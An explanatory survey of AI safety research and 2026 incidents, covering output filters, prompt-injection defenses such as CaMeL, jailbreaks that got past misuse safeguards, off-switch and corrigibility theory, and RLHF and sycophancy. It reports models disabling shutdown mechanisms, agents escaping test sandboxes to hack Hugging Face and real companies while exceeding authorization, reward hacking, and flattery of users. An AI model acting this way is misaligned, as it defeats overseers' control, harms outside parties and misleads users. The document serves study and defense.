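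Another of their theorems shows that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognize, as in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. If anyone can easily tell that an answer is harmful, a filter is easy to build.

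*LLM Censorship* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It argues that filtering by meaning can be *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can give the right answer in every case. For example, language models can write programs, and no general method can determine what every possible program will do. The paper also describes attacks that ask for several permitted pieces and combine them into something forbidden. A filter that judges each answer separately would not block the pieces, because each one is permitted.

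These results rule out a perfect filter under their assumptions, but they do not show how often a good filter will fail or how long an attacker will need to get past it. Virus scanners have a similar limit and are still useful. The main proof by Ball and colleagues also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. It does not apply to the linear probe in the 2026 system, which has that access, though the probe may still fail.

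### Limiting what injected text can do

Prompt injection allows a different approach because the user and the attacker are different people. The system can trust the user's request and distrust everything it reads while carrying it out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. An attacker may still fool the assistant but gains little by doing so.

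CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, applies this principle with two language models and ordinary software. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a team's chat messages and send him the time of a meeting.

1. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send the text to that address.
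2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. The *quarantined* model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no access to email or any other tool.
4. The software labels the address with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks these labels against rules that people wrote in advance, and allows or refuses the action.

A hostile chat message cannot add a step, such as forwarding the user's private files, because the model that writes the program never reads the chat. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the labels and rules are necessary. A rule against sending anything to an address from an untrusted source blocks this attack but also blocks the user's legitimate request.

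How much CaMeL reduces an assistant's usefulness depends on the test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites the original result, in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results from an adapted version, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, and the researchers had an interest in SecureClaw doing better.

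*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a rival system, found the same tradeoff. CaMeL blocked every attack when the rules were on, but it completed far fewer tasks. When the rules were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, so separating the two models is not enough by itself.

No design of this kind can protect a user who asks the assistant to open a file and do whatever it says, because that user has handed control to whoever wrote the file. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, which accounts for one of the two successful injections in its own tests. The other was a scoring error, because the assistant had only quoted hotel reviews that contained the text the benchmark checks for.

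Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a similar problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to them, and the resulting assistant used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. Attackers could still mislead it with fake cookie notices or small changes to the image on the screen. Adding a second model to check the screen raised token use to 6.57 times the undefended level but did not stop either attack.

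CaMeL's narrow guarantee, that injected text cannot cause actions the rules forbid, has held up so far. It does not protect against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the hostile text comes from the user, whose input the system treats as trusted.

### Misuse filters in late 2026

Filters remain the main protection against users who want dangerous information, and developers are still adjusting them. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a new filter. It blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is a good result against one known attack, but it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block new ones.

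False alarms also remain a problem. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Biologists can face a high refusal rate even when the rate across all users is low.

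In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, reports that each system produced feasible attack plans in under 12 hours. Two gave information about building and detonating a bomb, and two about attacking the electrical grid. The safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. The systems turned existing information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

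GAO's tests do not directly measure Constitutional Classifiers, because the versions in Anthropic's papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not ordinary bombs or firearms. The tests do show that safeguards can respond to an attack and still fail to stop someone who keeps trying.

Anthropic has also found its own filters inadequate for more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November 30 essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" those models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

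## What became of the early proposals for keeping a powerful AI safe?

People proposed ways to keep a powerful general AI safe long before anyone could build one. They suggested switching it off, keeping it in a box, letting it only answer questions, giving it rules, penalizing large side effects, or telling it to do what we mean. Writers had no capable system to test, so they judged these ideas by argument, usually imagining an agent that picks whatever action best serves a fixed goal.

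Language models have since provided some evidence that telling a model what we mean works far better than early writers expected. Confinement has worked less well. In 2026, models from four leading developers got into real companies' computer systems during tests. An off switch is easy to build, but nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to design an agent that has no reason to interfere with it.

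### Switching it off

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments" to keep intelligent machines under control. The standard objection is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if someone switches it off.

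Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. He pointed out that the AI would only need to take control of the detonator or the guard. Others replied that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs it to protect itself.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this dispute into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot aims to do whatever is best for the person it works for, but doesn't know whether an action it is considering would help or harm them. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

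Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. In that case, the robot does best by letting the person keep control of the off switch.

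Now let p be the probability that the person decides wrongly. Each mistake costs 10, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one, so waiting is worth

6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |
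| Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | 4 |
| Wait for a judge who errs 50% of the time | +5 | −5 | 1 |

*The off-switch game with example values.*

In this example, 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would do harm by acting at once. The robot leaves the switch alone only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, it would leave the switch alone only if the person were wrong less than 1% of the time.

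A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child turn it off. But a robot can also be confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if a programmer makes a mistake in the robot's model of what people value, the robot can lose its incentive to obey. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether letting a robot overrule a fallible person is an advantage or a flaw.

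Making the robot less certain about what the person wants strengthens its incentive to wait, but also makes it worse at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew with the number of available actions. They also assumed that the robot could learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

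*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Without that assumption, a robot that shares the person's goals may avoid being switched off even if the person is perfectly rational. The original result is still correct, but the fix works in fewer situations than it first seemed to.

### An agent that doesn't mind the button

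Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown without having to doubt itself. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not try to cause the press.
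4. Any other agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly the right size. Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 points by carrying on. If shutting down earns 0, it gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 200, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's expected score changes.

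*Utility indifference*, an idea of Armstrong's, keeps adjusting the reward so that the two outcomes stay equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent receives its normal score U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a score U<sub>S</sub> for shutting down properly, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed, a]

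E is the expected value. The correction adds the score the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any of its normal score just to make the press more or less likely.

The agent still fails the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work, which lowers the agent's normal score. The correction cancels any penalty for machines that keep running after a shutdown, so the agent has no reason to do that work.

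The agent also has an incentive to press its own shutdown button after bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction gives the agent that same score when the arm presses the button, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after a setback, so that people shut it down.

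Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machines, but the agent still acts as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles. *Human Control* (2023) found that utility indifference guarantees only a weak form of obedience, and only if the person stays vigilant and keeps the ability to shut the agent down. Utility indifference therefore counts as narrowed too.

Some later proposals change the requirements. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggests giving the agent the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but Goldstein considers this less serious. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires obedience only in specified circumstances and allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown when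 its actions would lead to catastrophe.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when they were instructed not to interfere with it.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September a research model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around its internet restrictions. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

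### Only answering questions, from inside a box

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, is an early careful study of an AI confined to a sealed environment and limited to answering questions. The usual objection is that people act on the answers, so a sufficiently clever system could persuade someone to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this objection in 2002 by playing the AI in text conversations with volunteers who were determined to keep it confined. The first two let it out.

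Early chatbots were close to the question-answering design, since they produced text and left people to act on it. Developers then connected the models to web browsers, email and programming tools, because an assistant that can carry out a task is more useful than one that only explains how. They abandoned the restriction without anyone refuting it. Keeping it would not have solved the misuse problem, since a dangerous answer can be enough for a user who wants to do harm.

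Developers kept using boxes, or isolated computer systems, for training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out and broke into parts of the company's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

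METR (2026), an independent evaluator, counted roughly 1,200 agents (running copies of models) that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The box failed because the test computers could reach an internal service for installing software, which had internet access and previously unknown flaws. The agents exploited these flaws to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

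Most of the agents already had the answer but believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores. The company had also run the agents without most of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

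Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during hacking exercises that a partner company had built. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

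The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first thought it believed this. A closer investigation found that the model had been explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran the model from the same point with clearer evidence, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

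Early writers were right that capable systems would get out of their boxes, but many of them expected it to happen differently. The models got out through software flaws and configuration mistakes, without having to persuade a guard, and the incidents did not require a superintelligence with plans of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts at concealment. Transformer, an AI news site, similarly described the Hugging Face attack as a way of pursuing the goal OpenAI had set.

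Containment has since become more demanding. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident and again in September. Its new controls, which include more monitoring of models by other models, add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In October the company said it would no longer let its most advanced models access the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

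Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so boxing still helps when it is done well. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident at OpenAI showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Boxing now has a narrower role, as one of several layers of protection that developers rely on.

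### Rules and patches

Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) set out three laws for robots: do not harm people, obey orders, and protect yourself, with the earlier laws taking priority. The story also shows how such rules can conflict. A robot given a casual order that would take it into danger ends up circling at the distance where the pull to obey equals the pull to protect itself.

Rules can also fail because they leave gaps. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if a system prefers a bad plan and its makers forbid that plan, it may switch to the most similar plan they did not forbid. Suppose a system whose goal is to make people happy gives 100 points to drugging everyone with heroin, 99 to using a new drug with the same effect, and 60 to helping people live well. If its makers forbid heroin, it will switch to the new drug, then to another drug once that one is forbidden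 too.

Soares and colleagues made the same objection to penalties for deception. Such a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compared adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an online essay, gives Eurisko, a program that designed fleets for a war game, as an early real example. Eurisko won a tournament in 1981 with slow, heavily armed ships. The organizers changed the rules to reward mobility, and it won again the next year with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the rest down.

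Another reader objected that people who write patches usually understand the system well enough to make their patches fairly general. The essay asks whether an AI could see enough example patches to work out the rest, and whether it would learn to manipulate people instead.

The argument that patches fail depends on three premises:

- The system has a goal that differs from what people want, and the patch leaves that goal in place.
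- The system searches widely and persistently enough to find other ways of reaching the goal.
- The patch is narrower than the harm, so some permitted plan is nearly as bad as the forbidden one.

### Do language models fit the argument?

Developers don't write a goal into a language model as a formula, and what the model pursues can vary with the prompt. But during a long task, a model can behave much like the agent in the argument.

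The July incident came close to a direct test. Early that month, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team noticed an outage in the software service. The team blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board the agents had set up there. On the day the rebuilt service was ready, agents found another way to exchange messages and got back onto the internet. The repair closed particular routes, but the agents still had unsolved tasks and kept searching.

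Other agents in the same incident don't fit the argument. Some read the message board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to join in. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and collect credentials for the group. Early writers had predicted that agents would seek such resources, but agents with a fixed goal would not have abandoned that goal so easily after reading one another's messages.

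A model's behavior also depended heavily on its setup. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. An agent that always searched for the best permitted route to a fixed goal would probably not have changed so much.

Training can also teach a model more than a list of banned actions. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a test outside the training. In a simulation modeled on the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

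The argument works best when an agent is struggling with a task and someone blocks one of several routes. It is less useful for predicting what happens when developers change the model's training or instructions. Such a patch can affect behavior that the developers didn't mention, but they can't rely on it to do so.

### Penalizing large side effects

A developer could try to avoid gaps by penalizing every large change to the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A general penalty on side effects would protect the vase even if nobody had thought to mention it.

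Deciding what counts as a change is hard. If the robot has to keep the world as it found it, it has a reason to stop people from changing things. If its impact is measured against a world in which it did nothing, it has a reason to undo the results of its own work. For example, a medical robot could cure a patient and then reduce its measured impact by making sure the patient died anyway.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli offered a partial answer in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They penalized the agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, because irreversible damage usually removes options. The method reduced side effects in small grid-shaped worlds, and a later version did so in a larger simulated game. Developers of language models have mostly controlled behavior in other ways, so the idea seems to have been abandoned without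 being shown to fail.

### Telling it to do what we mean

In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Early writers doubted that telling the machine to "do what we mean" would help, because they expected programmers to have to define "what we mean" as a formula. Soares and colleagues considered an AI told to maximize people's inner satisfaction. Its makers expect to correct it by saying when they are unhappy. Such a system might study which drugs satisfy people most, but it would still resist being stopped from giving them out.

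They allowed that a machine might know exactly what its makers intended and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. In July 2026, the blogger thezvi applied an old phrase for this, "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care", to OpenAI's models in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

Plain instructions to language models now achieve much of what early writers thought would need a mathematical formula. The models learn from ordinary text what people usually mean, including limits that nobody states. If a user asks for help making their grandmother happy, a chatbot suggests a visit or a phone call, without being told to rule out heroin. Further training, especially training that rewards the answers people prefer, makes models more likely to act on this understanding.

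Clear instructions also made a difference in the 2026 incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In a separate British government test, agents took unauthorized actions online. They had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, and the testers considered this a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI.

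Models that understood what we meant did not always do it. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the action it was considering was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". Another stopped because the system it was about to attack was outside its task, but it continued when another agent posted "GO". Asking for what we mean works for most ordinary requests, but it can fail when a model keeps working on a task it cannot complete by permitted means. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop in that situation.

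## Did rewarding the answers people prefer make models behave well?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between its outputs, so nobody has to define good behavior exactly. It made language models much better at following instructions, and developers still build on it. But it rewards whatever people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery or of work that only looks right.

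### Learning a goal from comparisons

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated robot to do backflips without having to define a good backflip. They used a repeating cycle:

1. The robot tries out some movements.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
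3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's behavior to earn higher scores.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is closely related to the rating system for chess players:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(r<sub>A</sub>) + exp(r<sub>B</sub>))

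r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that a person will choose A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so training changes the scores more after a choice that the formula gave a low probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction at or below 95%.

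A robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the same task, but it produced a less elegant backflip. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed.

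In some of the experiments, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons instead of a person. When it compared clips only from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies never ended. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this, much as adversarial training works because it keeps attacking the current network.

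In the other failure, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because the people judging the clips were mistaken. OpenAI solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

### From robots to chatbots

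GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had learned to continue text rather than to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called InstructGPT, trained in three steps with the help of about 40 hired contractors. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model was trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

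A model that only chases the score may drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that the first step had produced:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The model now gives this answer with probability π(y|x), and before reinforcement learning it did so with probability π<sub>0</sub>(y|x). The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

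Suppose an answer scores 3.0 and has become 100 times as likely as it was. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.92 and the adjusted score is 2.08. A second answer that scores 2.5 and is as likely as before has no penalty, so it ranks higher. With β = 0.02, the first answer ranks higher because its adjusted score is 2.91.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Imitating the example answers accounted for part of the gain. Training on the comparisons added to it, since the contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the example answers.

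InstructGPT also improved on some measures besides people's preferences. On tasks such as summarizing a text, it made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, though it was no less biased. The small model that beat GPT-3 was an exception on truthfulness, where it scored slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

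### Too much of a good score

A reward model only approximates people's judgments, so training against it can favor answers that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

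The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one the reward model likes best. Gao and colleagues found that the true score then follows

R = d(a − b·d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a true score of only 0.75. They worked out this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

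Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

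These experiments measure how poorly a reward model copies the large model that serves as its judge. They cannot show what happens when the judge is wrong, because they defined its scores as correct.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

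To find out whether people's choices were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers. Optimizing answers against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

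In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. The restoration took about a day.

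The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI gave their opinion more weight. Its release process did not test for sycophancy. Because user approval was both part of the training and a main reason for the release, it was a poor way to detect that the model had learned to seek approval too much.

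### What changed, and what the measurements show

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back sycophantic models even if users liked them. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also rated GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the ratings as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Tests by outsiders are important here because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to improve a similar score.

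Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of good guidance. Its sycophancy rate in relationship advice was half that of the previous version, and it improved in other areas too.

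Outside tests show less steady progress. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, so the latest of the three scored about the same as the first. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

Results also depend heavily on the test. *PersistBench* (2026) tests models that have stored memories about the user. On its sycophancy cases, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 76% and Grok-4 99%. Benchmarks like this use situations meant to bring out the behavior, while Anthropic's 9% is an estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

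Studies disagree about how much harm sycophancy does and whether users want it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Stanford researchers with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize, but they trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investing and giving money away. Their chatbot favored arguments for whatever the person already leaned towards, but talking to it still moved people away from their first inclination on average, probably because it also gave them useful information. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Both results can be true, since people may want support in a quarrel and information about an investment.

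### How much of the blame belongs to human preferences?

Models can become sycophantic before preference training, which most researchers had assumed was the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

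This weakens the case against human preferences but does not settle it, because the example answers may have come from other models that had themselves been through preference training. None of the three models learned from live thumbs-up ratings, so the result does not rule out those ratings as a cause in the GPT-4o case, as OpenAI suspects.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human choices directly, separating justified agreement from agreement with claims that needed correction. They found that the preference for agreement was weak overall and varied with who was choosing.

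| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

*How much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Source: Bhattacharjee and colleagues.*

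Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred answers that agreed with wrong moral claims, while people in the Community Alignment project slightly preferred answers that disagreed. Developers can therefore reduce inappropriate agreement by choosing whose preferences they collect and what they ask those people to judge. But some inappropriate agreement arises after training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased it by about seven percentage points.

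### Does this success refute the early pessimism?

Optimists argue that RLHF shows early writers were wrong to think programmers would have to define human wishes exactly. InstructGPT's contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, yet the model learned something more general than their individual choices. It could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, although its fine-tuning data contained few examples of either. People who had supplied none of the training data liked its answers about as much as those who had. The wider improvement in Opus 4.7 also suggests that rewarding good behavior in one area can produce it in others.

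Skeptics accept these results but point out that people could mostly tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them, as it did with the robot hand. Users can misjudge answers about their own lives too. An Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations found rare cases in which Claude undermined people's ability to make decisions. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that those people at first rated the conversations positively. Skeptics expect more such errors as models take on work too long or specialized for people to check.

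Developers noticed the known failures and reduced them by adding depth lines, withdrawing the update and rewarding answers that were less sycophantic. Optimists can cite these fixes, but each one depended on somebody eventually recognizing the problem, and a failure that nobody recognizes would not appear in the record.

RLHF is strong evidence against the early pessimists' claim that a machine can learn what people want only from an exact definition. Gao and colleagues' results support the pessimists' warning that pursuing an imperfect measure too hard eventually makes things worse. Neither is much evidence for or against the claim that a far more capable system would resist correction. RLHF is a partial fix because it makes models more helpful and often more truthful, but does not reliably make them behave well where their judges can be fooled.

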